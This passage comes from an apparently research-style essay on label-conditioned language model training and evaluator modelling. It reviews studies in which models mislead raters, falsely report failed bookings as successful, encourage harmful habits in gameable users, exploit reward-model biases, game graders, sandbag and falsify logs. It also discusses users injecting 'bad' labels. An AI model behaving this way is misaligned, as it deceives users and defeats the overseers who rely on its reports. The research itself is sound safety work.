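A penalty on complexity could favour a model that learns quality over one that learns the rater's opinion, but Christiano and colleagues offer a counterexample. The direct translator may start out simpler, because it only needs to find an answer that the predictor has already computed, whereas a human simulator needs a model of how people reason about the world. As the predictor becomes more sophisticated, though, its internal concepts could move further from human ones, which makes translation more complex. Human reasoning doesn't become more complex, so at some point it becomes simpler to simulate the human. A penalty on computation time has a similar problem, although they are more hopeful about that approach.

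Even for a less advanced predictor, quality can be harder to learn than the citation rater's opinion, because checking whether a chemistry answer is correct requires knowledge of chemistry, while almost anyone can spot a citation. A preference for simplicity favours learning quality only when quality is easier to recognise than the things that impress the rater.

Another reply is that a pretrained model already knows many facts, so finetuning may only have to connect the word "good" with answers that fit them. This seems likely to happen quickly, and it would capture most of the available information about the labels (0.610 of the 0.971 bits in our example). But training would still favour learning about the rater, which would provide the remaining 0.361 bits.

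Pretraining also teaches models about people and their opinions. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor needs a good model of human behaviour anyway, which the reporter could reuse. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models which process both images and text have built-in estimates of news outlets' credibility. These estimates correlate with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that scores outlets, though the study covers only eight outlets. Pretraining could therefore help a network to model the rater as much as it helps with quality.

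The third reply seems the strongest for simple cases like ours. A network can fit the labels perfectly without anything resembling a model of a person. The rule "correct or has a citation" predicts every verdict using two features of the text, neither of which refers to a rater.

Sometimes the network can predict the labels without representing correctness. If every correct answer in the data also had a citation, "has a citation" would predict all the labels by itself. If only half of the correct answers had one, citations alone would leave 0.625 bits of uncertainty, and the network would predict better by learning about correctness too. But it still wouldn't need to represent anyone's opinion.

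A model of the rater becomes more useful when many of the rater's mistakes have a common cause. Suppose a hurried rater trusts citations without checking them, misses errors near the end of long answers, and assumes that equations are right. A network could learn these as three unrelated cues. If it instead learned that the rater doesn't check details, it could also predict mistakes that were rare or absent in training, such as approving a made-up statistic. The loss doesn't directly favor this more general explanation, but it might take less capacity than separate cues as the list of weaknesses grows.

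### Labels that say who is judging

A model can benefit much more from representing the rater separately from the quality under some label designs than under others. With a single rater, "good" always means that this person approved, and similar answers never get different labels because different people judged them. The model therefore needs only one variable for whether an answer gets the good label.

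Adding more raters without naming them doesn't change this. Suppose a second rater, who checks sources and rejects all wrong answers, judges half of the data. Wrong answers with citations now get "good" half the time and "bad" half the time, and the model can't predict which from the text, so the raters' disagreement becomes noise. These answers make up a tenth of the data, which leaves an average of 0.1 bits of uncertainty per label.

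If the label also identifies the rater, as in "rater 1: good", this uncertainty disappears. The network now predicts better if it learns that raters can disagree about the same answer. To do so, it has to combine information about the answer and the rater. A developer could then ask for text that the careful rater would approve.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that works this way. Their dataset had 107,620 social media comments, and five people from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment for toxicity. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, the raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. Classifiers usually learn from the average or majority verdict, which hides these disagreements.

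Their model instead predicts how each person would rate a comment. It combines three kinds of learned vectors:

- a content vector for the comment, from a language model trained on tweets
- group vectors for characteristics the rater reported, such as gender, race, age and politics
- a vector for the individual rater, which captures how that person differs from the groups

The group vectors help because most people rated only about 20 comments. Another network learns how the three interact, since a person might be stricter than average about one kind of comment and more lenient about another. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined ratings. It was also better at predicting the combined ratings, with an error of 0.27 instead of 0.41.

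Developers can use the model to choose a "jury", such as six men and six women, and take its predicted verdict. When 18 online moderators chose juries, 14% of the classifications changed. So who is judging affects the verdict, and a network can learn how from an ordinary dataset.

Gordon and colleagues' model is a classifier that predicts ratings, not a language model that writes text for a named rater. They also built the separation between a rater's opinion and the quality being rated into the architecture by giving each rater a vector, so the result doesn't show that a language model would learn that separation by itself. People can also reasonably disagree about toxicity, so a rater who differs from the majority isn't necessarily making a mistake.

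Names also reveal only the differences between raters. If all of them trust invented citations, comparing them won't show that this is a mistake. Gordon and colleagues note a similar limit to their method of combining many simulated juries. It protects against errors in the model's predictions for a few jurors, but less well against errors that affect most of them.

Written critiques can also help by giving the reason for a verdict. If the citation rater wrote "well sourced" about wrong answers and "correct" about right ones, the critiques would separate the rater's weakness for citations from the correctness of the answers. But a rater who believes the citation will probably call a wrong answer correct, and then the critique contains the same mistake as a one-word label.

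Critiques can also mix personal taste with general standards. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, where they infer a person's criteria from their past writing. Their system keeps only criteria that hold across the person's history, then trains on how well those criteria distinguish the person's own text from competent imitations by language models. A criterion like "clearly written" wouldn't distinguish them, because the imitations meet it too. The same contrast could help separate a critic's habits from praise that any critic would give.

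### Tags for reliable and unreliable sources

Labels could also tell a model how far to trust the person or program behind them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether language models can learn this from ordinary next-token prediction. They used two random six-character strings as tags, to represent two sources. Each tagged statement linked a made-up alias to a famous person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. The experiment had two stages:

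1. Finetune the model on tagged statements and, as separate examples, questions and answers about the aliases. For one tag, the answers always fit the person in the statement, so xyz would be a queen. For the other tag, they never did.
2. Finetune the model on new tagged statements about other people, without any questions or answers. Then test how well it answers questions about the new aliases, and count an answer as right if it fits the person in the statement.

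The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and six questions about each of 4,000 famous people. The researchers ran it 20 times with different random tags and aliases. After the second stage, the model answered better when the statement about an alias had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant.

Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. That stage contained no questions, and the model learned to predict both kinds of statement equally well. The first stage had changed how much the model took from each source when it learned something new.

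The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were in the first stage. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. As the tags became more informative, the difference in how the model treated them grew. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other was wrong 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a statement fit the answers it had seen. It absorbed false statements with the usually reliable tag more than true statements with the usually unreliable one. A model that learned to rely on a rater this way could likewise reproduce the rater's occasional mistakes.

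#### How far the result goes

Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It weakened as each weight update used more examples, and effectively disappeared when each update used almost the whole dataset, although the models also did worse overall. The effect also required the person's name to come last in the statement.

When the researchers directly asked the model for the name behind an alias, it did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. This is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on trust, and the researchers couldn't explain it. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model did better on statements with the reliable tag.

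The model probably also didn't answer by retrieving a definition's tag and using it to judge whether the definition was reliable. In the standard set-up, linear probes on its activations couldn't recover which tag had accompanied an alias's definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some evidence that the first stage had instead changed the effect of later weight updates. For definitions with the reliable tag, the updates that helped the model predict the definition were more closely aligned with the ones that would help it answer the related questions. A network can apparently treat two sources differently without keeping a record of each statement's source that linear probes can detect.

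Another version of the experiment is closer to label-conditioned training. The researchers put each statement directly before the question, so the model could read the tag as it answered. It learned to use statements with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, and did the same for new aliases. However, the tags described the source of a fact rather than a verdict on writing. One could test the same idea with feedback by training a model on verdicts from a careful rater and a careless one, giving each rater a meaningless tag, and checking whether the model learns which rater's approval indicates quality.

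#### Reliability stated in the prompt

In several tests from 2026, researchers instead told an already trained model how reliable a source was. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a wrong suggestion from a source, and described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma, an open Google model, followed the suggestion in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases respectively. Qwen3-32B followed it at similar rates whether the stated reliability was low or high.

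Models can respond to a source's stated reliability without using it correctly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), versions of Gemma and Qwen shifted towards a source's answer even when the prompt described the source as right 0% of the time, which should have made them less likely to choose that answer. They also shifted further towards a source described as 1% reliable than towards one described as 5% reliable.

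*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) explains, in an overview of related work, that a model can make mistakes like these either because it misjudges how reliable a source is or because it estimates the reliability correctly but fails to use the estimate. The second explanation is more natural when the prompt states the reliability outright. A label-conditioned model could have either problem with its evaluator.

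*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) notes that its experiments, which describe sources in short summaries, measure how models respond to a description, not whether they can learn a source's reliability from experience. The tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments were random strings, so the model could learn their meaning only from how well each source's statements fit the rest of the data. A feedback label such as "good" falls between these cases, since it starts with an ordinary meaning from pretraining.

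## How a learned model of the evaluator could be exploited

A label-conditioned model that has learned its evaluator's mistakes will reproduce them when a developer asks for "good" answers. If raters tend to approve invented citations, the developer will get more invented citations, whether or not the network represents the raters internally.

Conditioning a language model on feedback labels could cause harm in three ways. The model could write text that wins approval without deserving it. A user could ask for the "bad" label, or type something that the model reads as a label. Developers could also train new models on text that earlier models wrote to win approval, so that the evaluator's mistakes build up. All three could happen even if the model has learned only a separate writing pattern for each label. A representation of the evaluator would add to the danger if it helped the model win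 approval in ways that its training data hardly covers.

### How far one round can go

Let p(x) be the probability that a model trained on the same text without labels would write x. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained label-conditioned model changes this probability by a factor of

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{good})}{p(x)} = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})} \le \frac{1}{p(\text{good})}.$$

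The inequality holds because no text can have an approval rate above 1. In the running example, raters approve the correct answer A 50% of the time and the wrong answer B, with its made-up citation, 90% of the time. The overall approval rate is 0.66, so no answer can become more than 1/0.66, or about 1.52, times as common. B becomes 1.36 times as common, which raises its share from 40% to about 55%.

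The limit also applies to whole categories of text. If one answer in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, at most about 1.5 in 10,000 "good" answers will contain it, however much raters like it. A model trained only on approved answers, without labels, has the same protection because it is trained toward the same distribution.

The limit on how much conditioning can raise a text's probability is weaker for rarer labels. In the pretraining experiments on toxicity by Korbak and colleagues, only about 5% of sentences were labeled "good", so conditioning on that label can make a sentence up to 20 times more likely. Each sentence has its own label, so these factors can multiply over a long text. Any particular wording of a written critique may be so improbable that the limit has almost no practical effect.

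The limit is also weak on hard questions, where few answers deserve approval. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and raters approve every correct answer plus the 5% of wrong answers that contain a convincing mistake. About 6% of answers then win approval, so the limit is a factor of 17. Conditioning on "good" raises the share of correct answers from 1% to 17%, but the other 83% are all mistakes that raters miss, whereas raters would have caught 95% of the wrong answers before conditioning.

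### Approval without quality in practice

No published experiment seems to have measured this effect in a label-conditioned model. The best-known evidence dates from 2024 and involves models trained in other ways.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used PPO to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They then paid people to check the output, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. To see whether mistakes had become more convincing, they looked at problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, and counted how often people accepted the wrong output:

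| Task and source of reward | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, reward model built from general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training barely changed the share of output that was correct. Both versions of the story model made up evidence, but people found the trained version's inventions, which included some statistics, more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on a few tests of their own. Its wrong programs often passed all of these tests, although the model had never seen them in training.

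#### What a second look found

These results now look much less general. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code behind them in a 2026 ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model, which didn't see the story at all, had no way to check its answers.

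Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both networks the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward rose with it. They then shortened the stories again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return.

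They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues still found that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but in the story task the models could learn almost nothing except persuasion. The citation rater creates a similar situation by never checking sources. Models should gain less from persuasion when raters can check answers and the models can find the right ones.

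#### Picking out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied ratings from users instead of paid raters. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, over several rounds on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

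In one task the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling.

In a therapy task, the researchers made only some of the users "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Background information about each user hinted at whether they were gameable. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and to give everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

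Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Labels that identify the rater, such as "rater 1: good", would remove this protection, because a model can learn each rater's weaknesses separately. A developer who then asks for answers rater 1 would approve of is also requesting answers that fool rater 1.

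KTO never puts the rating into the model's input, so this isn't evidence about conditioning on labels specifically. However, Williams and colleagues found similar results in early experiments with a form of expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own best-rated answers. They argue that flawed feedback causes the problem, and that any method that optimises for such feedback well enough will have it too.

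#### Exploiting weaknesses that training didn't reward

In these experiments, training rewarded the tricks that the models learned. A language model that learned a more general model of its evaluator might also use tricks that training never rewarded.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model that exploited what it knew about its evaluator. They taught it about a set of biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. The model had connected what it had learned about reward models with a general tendency to act on it, since a separate habit for each rewarded bias wouldn't explain why it exploited the others.

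The strongest claim about evaluator modelling predicts this kind of behaviour, but the researchers produced it on purpose and without label-conditioned training. A label-conditioned model would have to make the connection itself. For example, it might read in one document that its raters trust footnotes, then add footnotes when conditioned on the label "good", even though no labelled answer contained any.

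More recent models sometimes act on information about a grader without any such preparation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight situations where an unwanted action earns a high score. In one, the prompt states that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. In another, the model works in customer service and has to send every customer a rating link. The researchers checked whether it left out the link more often when the customer was angry.

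All the leading models tested exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most situations. In all four pairs of open models compared before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the rate of exploitation was higher afterwards, by between 32% and 170% of its original level. The increase was much larger in coding tasks than elsewhere. Some of it may reflect greater skill, since the models before this training struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything. Still, models needed little skill to pick an answer that the prompt had already described as high-scoring.

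### Asking for the bad label

A label-conditioned model has to learn how to write rejected text in order to predict it well. For example, Luo and colleagues' model solved far fewer mathematics problems after a negative critique than after a positive one. They comment that conditioning on negative feedback is rarely useful, which is true when it produces wrong answers to mathematics problems, but a user might have plenty of uses for insecure code or abusive messages.

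The earlier limit also applies to the "bad" label, with p(bad) in place of p(good). If the evaluator rejects 1% of text, the "bad" label can make rejected text up to 100 times as likely. If it rejects 95%, as in the toxicity experiment, the label can raise the probability of any sentence by at most about 5%. A label that singles out rare and dangerous text is therefore the most useful one to an attacker, and also the one that a developer concerned about safety would most want to use.

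How easily a user can supply the label depends on its format. Korbak and colleagues used new tokens that don't occur in ordinary text, so a developer could remove them from anything a user types. Cui and colleagues used plain text such as "[low]", which anyone can type and which might also appear in a web page the model reads. Written critiques are even harder to filter out because a paraphrase may work as well as the original. Luo and colleagues enclosed their critiques in special markers, which helps only if the model ignores similar text outside them.

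A filtered model is less useful to this kind of attacker because it never trained on the rejected text. It may still be able to write such text, since filters miss things and models generalise, but the attacker has no label that triggers it. This disadvantage of labels does not depend on how well the network models its evaluator.

### When approved text becomes training data

The limit of 1/p(good) holds for one round of conditioning. Suppose developers sample answers with "good" in front, ask the raters to label the new answers, train a new model on them, and condition that model on "good" too. As in Luo and colleagues' online training, every round multiplies an answer's probability by its chance of approval again, before rescaling. In the running example, B wins approval 1.8 times as often as A, so each round multiplies the odds of B against A by 1.8:

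| Rounds | Answers that are B (%) | Answers that raters approve (%) | Answers that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 66 | 60 |
| 1 | 55 | 72 | 45 |
| 2 | 68 | 77 | 32 |
| 3 | 80 | 82 | 20 |
| 4 | 87 | 85 | 13 |
| 5 | 93 | 87 | 7 |

A developer who looked only at approval would see it rise steadily from 66% to 87% over five rounds, and would miss the fall in accuracy from 60% to 7%.

These figures assume that every model fits its data perfectly, that developers train only on the newest answers, and that the raters' habits never change. The example also allows only two answers, which leaves out a correct answer with a genuine citation. Suppose we add one that makes up 1% of the original answers and wins approval 95% of the time. Its frequency relative to B would grow by less than 6% per round, so it would need nearly 70 rounds to catch up. The loop eventually favours the answer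 the evaluator approves most often, but it can favour a worse one for many rounds if that one was common at the start.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analysed a similar loop without labels. Its motivating example is an image generator that offers a user several pictures, and the user's favourite goes into the training data of a later model. If the user picks one of K pictures, a single round can make any picture at most K times as common, so offering fewer pictures slows the process.

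They also prove that as K grows, t rounds of picking and retraining become equivalent to reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength β = 1/t, so each additional round acts like weakening the penalty. If the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate, their loop changes the probabilities exactly as the loop with labels does. The average reward keeps rising until all the outputs have the highest reward the original model could reach, and variety disappears along the way.

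Mixing in original data prevents this runaway effect. Ferbach and colleagues show that the model then stays within a bounded distance of the original distribution, although its average reward still rises. In the running example, if half of each round's training text comes from the original collection, B's share of the "good" answers levels off at about 68% instead of approaching 100%. That is still worse than the 55% after a single round.

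Label-conditioned pretraining on a fixed collection doesn't involve such a loop, but *Quark* and the online stage of Luo and colleagues' method do. When Luo and colleagues requested concise answers, the loop amplified what the evaluator praised, and answer length collapsed.

### Is reinforcement learning more dangerous?

In a post about their pretraining experiments, Korbak and colleagues argue that conditional training is less likely than reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in an evaluator, though they present their arguments as hypotheses. One is that a model conditioned on "good" imitates the web text the evaluator approved, and isn't trained to push its score beyond that. They compare this to quantilization, a proposal for safer decision-making in which an agent picks at random from, say, the top 10% of actions instead of always taking the one that scores highest. They also suggest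 that exploitation is less likely because the model never influences its own training data.

The limit of 1/p(good) supports the comparison with quantilization, at least for one round and a perfect fit. But label conditioning's advantage comes from how hard it optimises, which developers can also adjust in reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that reinforcement learning with a drift penalty is also a form of conditioning, and that changing the penalty's weight, β, has the same effect as scaling the reward. Suppose the reward for an answer is its approval rate. With β at 1, the best policy would write B about 50% of the time, slightly less than label conditioning does. With β at 0.1, it would write B 97% of the time.

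The argument about training data applies only to fixed datasets, because a label-conditioned model in a retraining loop influences the data it learns from. Five rounds of retraining brought B to 93%. So a fair comparison should match the two methods by how far they move the model from its starting point and account for whether either generates its own data.

#### A predictor of what, exactly?

Korbak and colleagues also argue that a conditionally trained model remains a predictor of web text, which makes its behaviour easier to reason about. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a long analysis by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, develops this view. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" will show, meaning the processes that turn events in the world into training text. Hubinger and his co-authors consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get strong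 capabilities out of such models.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also raises a serious objection to relying on feedback labels. A developer can condition a predictor only on observations, not directly on facts about the world. In the paper's example of a guarded diamond, taken from Christiano and colleagues, one can ask for futures in which the camera shows a diamond, but not for futures in which the diamond is there. Similarly, the "good" label records that a rater approved of an answer, not that the answer was right. A good predictor infers what probably caused the label, and one possible cause is that the answer fooled the rater.

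Exploitation becomes a greater concern as the requested rating becomes more extreme. If a developer asks for an answer that every rater loved, on a question no honest expert can answer, the most plausible author may be a skilled liar. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns of a related danger, that a predictor may imitate other AI systems, including malicious ones, when its prompt makes them the likely source of a text. A label that only an unusually persuasive system could earn might have this effect. No experiment described here tests this possibility, and most current feedback labels are much less demanding.

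#### Lower scores at equal accuracy

In one of the few direct comparisons, Luo and colleagues found that their feedback-conditional policy matched GRPO's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, but GPT-5-nano gave its answers lower scores than GRPO's during training. They take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking, which is raising the score by exploiting flaws in the evaluator.

That explanation is possible, but there are others. GPT-5-nano scored overall quality, not only correctness, so GRPO's answers could have scored higher by being clearer or better organised, which wouldn't be exploitation. GRPO also trained directly on these scores, while the feedback-conditional policy trained on critiques, so we should expect GRPO to score higher even if neither method exploited anything. The two measures also cover different answers, since the scores come from training problems and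 the accuracy from benchmarks.

Mathematics with an answer key also gives a model little opportunity to fool the evaluator about correctness. A better test would follow Wen and colleagues and look only at wrong answers. If GPT-5-nano, without access to the answer key, judged GRPO's wrong answers more favourably than those of the feedback-conditional policy, that would suggest GRPO had learned to make its mistakes convincing. For the feedback-conditional policy, the test should examine the written critiques as well as the scores, because the policy learned from the critiques.

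#### An explicit slot for approval

Label-conditioned training might be more dangerous than reinforcement learning because it puts the evaluator's verdict in the model's input. In reinforcement learning, the score changes the weights from outside, and the model has to infer what earned it. In label-conditioned training, every example pairs a verdict with the text that received it. If the network needed a variable for the verdict, the label would already provide one. Other parts of the network or an attacker could then use that variable.

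Developers can, however, see and control the feedback label, so they can remove or replace it and measure what changes. If a model trained by reinforcement learning forms beliefs about its grader, they have no equivalent input to change. A model can also respond to a label without pursuing approval.

Reinforcement learning can lead a model to think about graders even without a slot for approval. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, examined the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 during the capabilities-focused part of its training. The study uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model is in. In one test, the model discussed whether hidden checks would catch it if it changed its survey answers. In another, it speculated that a language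 model would score how believable its response was.

Over this training, metagaming became more common in both alignment and capability tests. The trend also appeared in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. The model even searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report similar increases in more recent training runs.

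Thinking about a grader doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. In the survey test, metagaming increased but the rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it had started. Later safety training also had mixed effects:

| Test | Metagaming before and after safety training (%) | Misaligned actions before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |

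Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the improvement in the first row meant that the model had come to behave well for the right reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

Nobody appears to have looked for metagaming in a label-conditioned model, so we can't say whether labels produce less of it than reinforcement learning does. The contrastive belief tests of Højmark and colleagues could help answer this. For now, the evidence that models reason about graders and act on that reasoning is much stronger for reinforcement learning, partly because researchers have studied it far more.

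### Safeguards

Korbak and colleagues kept their models from generating the "bad" token, but a user could still supply it, so developers also need to remove it from user messages, retrieved documents and tool output. They can go further by giving the model labels through a separate input instead of in the text, as Castillo and colleagues did with their descriptive labels.

None of this affects the mistakes that come with the "good" label. Invented citations follow from a perfectly legitimate request for approval.

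**Using varied evaluators.** Suppose developers label an answer "good" only if two independent raters approve it. If both raters come from the same pool, A passes 25% of the time and B passes 81% of the time. Conditioning on "good" then raises B's share to 68%, compared with 55% when only one rater has to approve. Because the raters share a weakness, requiring both to approve makes the problem worse, by exactly as much as a second round of training would.

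If the second rater checks sources, approving A 90% of the time and B only 10%, then A passes 45% of the time and B 9%, so B's share falls to 12%. The evaluators need to make different mistakes, and adding more similar evaluators is no substitute for that.

Williams and colleagues tried a version of this by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, even if the user had liked them. This often reduced bad behaviour but didn't reliably eliminate it. In the booking task, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and more often tried to talk users out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety data worked worse. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the model's harmful behaviour in the therapy task, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Developers therefore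 need to reserve at least one evaluator for testing only, and use it on the same kinds of conversations that the model trained on.

**Inoculation prompting**, a technique from 2025, adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, so training is less likely to make it the model's default. To inoculate against invented citations, a developer could put "cite sources whether or not they exist" before the training questions, where it would work much like a "bad" label written in plain words.

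*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) includes a small demonstration with harmless traits. The researchers trained a model on responses that were both playful and brief, and treated brevity as the unwanted trait. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts, but hardly any briefer. However, if the instruction draws out more of a trait than the training responses contain, training can push the trait below its original level.

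The method requires developers to know which weakness they want to counter, and it doesn't remove the behaviour. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), tested models trained on insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Inoculating the models with a prompt describing a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated the bad behaviour under ordinary prompts. But telling the model "You are evil" brought it back fairly easily. Even the instruction "You write secure code" brought some of it back, so screening for requests that sound malicious wouldn't be enough.

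## Interpretability tests for a representation of the evaluator

A label-conditioned model's output may not show whether the network has an internal variable for its evaluator's verdict. Researchers can use probes to look for one, then alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

No published study appears to have taken both steps for an evaluator's verdict in a label-conditioned language model. The closest work covers models trained in other ways and small label-conditioned agents in simple games.

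### What a verdict probe might be reading

The rater described earlier approves every correct answer, and also approves wrong answers that contain a citation. Because only one answer in ten is wrong but contains a citation, a probe could predict 90% of this rater's verdicts by detecting only whether an answer is correct. High accuracy would therefore be weak evidence that the network represents the rater's opinion.

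Length and tone are also possible shortcuts. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains probes on the difference between a network's activations for a preferred answer and a rejected one. If people tend to prefer longer answers, such a probe could succeed by detecting length. This is a realistic concern, since *One Bias After Another* (2026) corrects reward models by removing activation directions that correlate with length.

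In a label-conditioned model, the probe might simply read the label in the prompt. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered scores from a model's activations at the tokens where the scores appeared, with an R² above 0.85 in late layers (1 would be perfect). To keep the probe from relying on the label, an experimenter should put the same label before every test answer.

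A failed probe can mislead as well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a way to split a probe's loss into three parts, due to Zhu and Rudzicz. If V is the verdict and h the activations, then

$$\text{probe loss} = H(V) - I(V;h) + \text{probe error},$$

where H(V) is the uncertainty about the verdict, I(V;h) is the information that the activations contain about it, and the error measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A high loss could mean that the information is missing, or that the probe was too simple to extract it. A more powerful probe has less error, but it might work out the verdict for itself from other information in the activations.

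### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. The probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

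| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three did equally well on the real task, but the larger neural network memorised random labels almost as well, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a network stores information. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but they were more selective on the second.

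The method assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its own probing method reached 74% on a control task. The probing method looked unselective by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but other tests in the paper suggested that it was selective.

For verdicts on whole answers, the more serious problem is that random labels don't rule out shortcuts. Here is how two ideal probes would do on new answers judged by the citation rater:

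| What the probe reads | Real verdicts (%) | Verdicts shuffled among all answers (%) | Verdicts shuffled among wrong answers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Correctness and citations | 100 | 60 | 90 |

With the ordinary control, the probe that reads only correctness has an impressive-looking selectivity of 30 points. If the experimenter shuffles verdicts only among wrong answers, its selectivity falls to zero while the other probe still has 10 points, because this second control removes from the score whatever the verdicts have in common with correctness.

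*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and every main probe outperformed this control.

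The same approach can be applied to an evaluator by scoring the probe on a disagreement set and matching the answers for length and tone. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides another useful baseline by comparing its probes with predictions from a separate text encoder. If the encoder predicts an evaluator's verdicts equally well, the probe may have found information that any good description of the text would contain.

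### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in a language model's activations that could easily be mistaken for a representation of approval. They started with a guessing game in which a player rewrites a paragraph to meet a secret criterion, such as including a dash. A user scores each attempt +1 or −1. After a success or five failures, the player gets a new paragraph with the same criterion.

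Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these conversations, using 50 criteria. In each one, the player made wrong guesses at first, discovered the criterion at a randomly chosen paragraph, and then met it on the first try every time. The researchers passed the conversations through Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and recorded its activations in the first paragraph after the discovery. If that paragraph was "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", they compared the words after the dash with those before it. Averaging the difference over all conversations C gave the axis:

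$$v = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left(\bar{h}^{\,c}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}^{\,c}_{\text{before}}\right).$$

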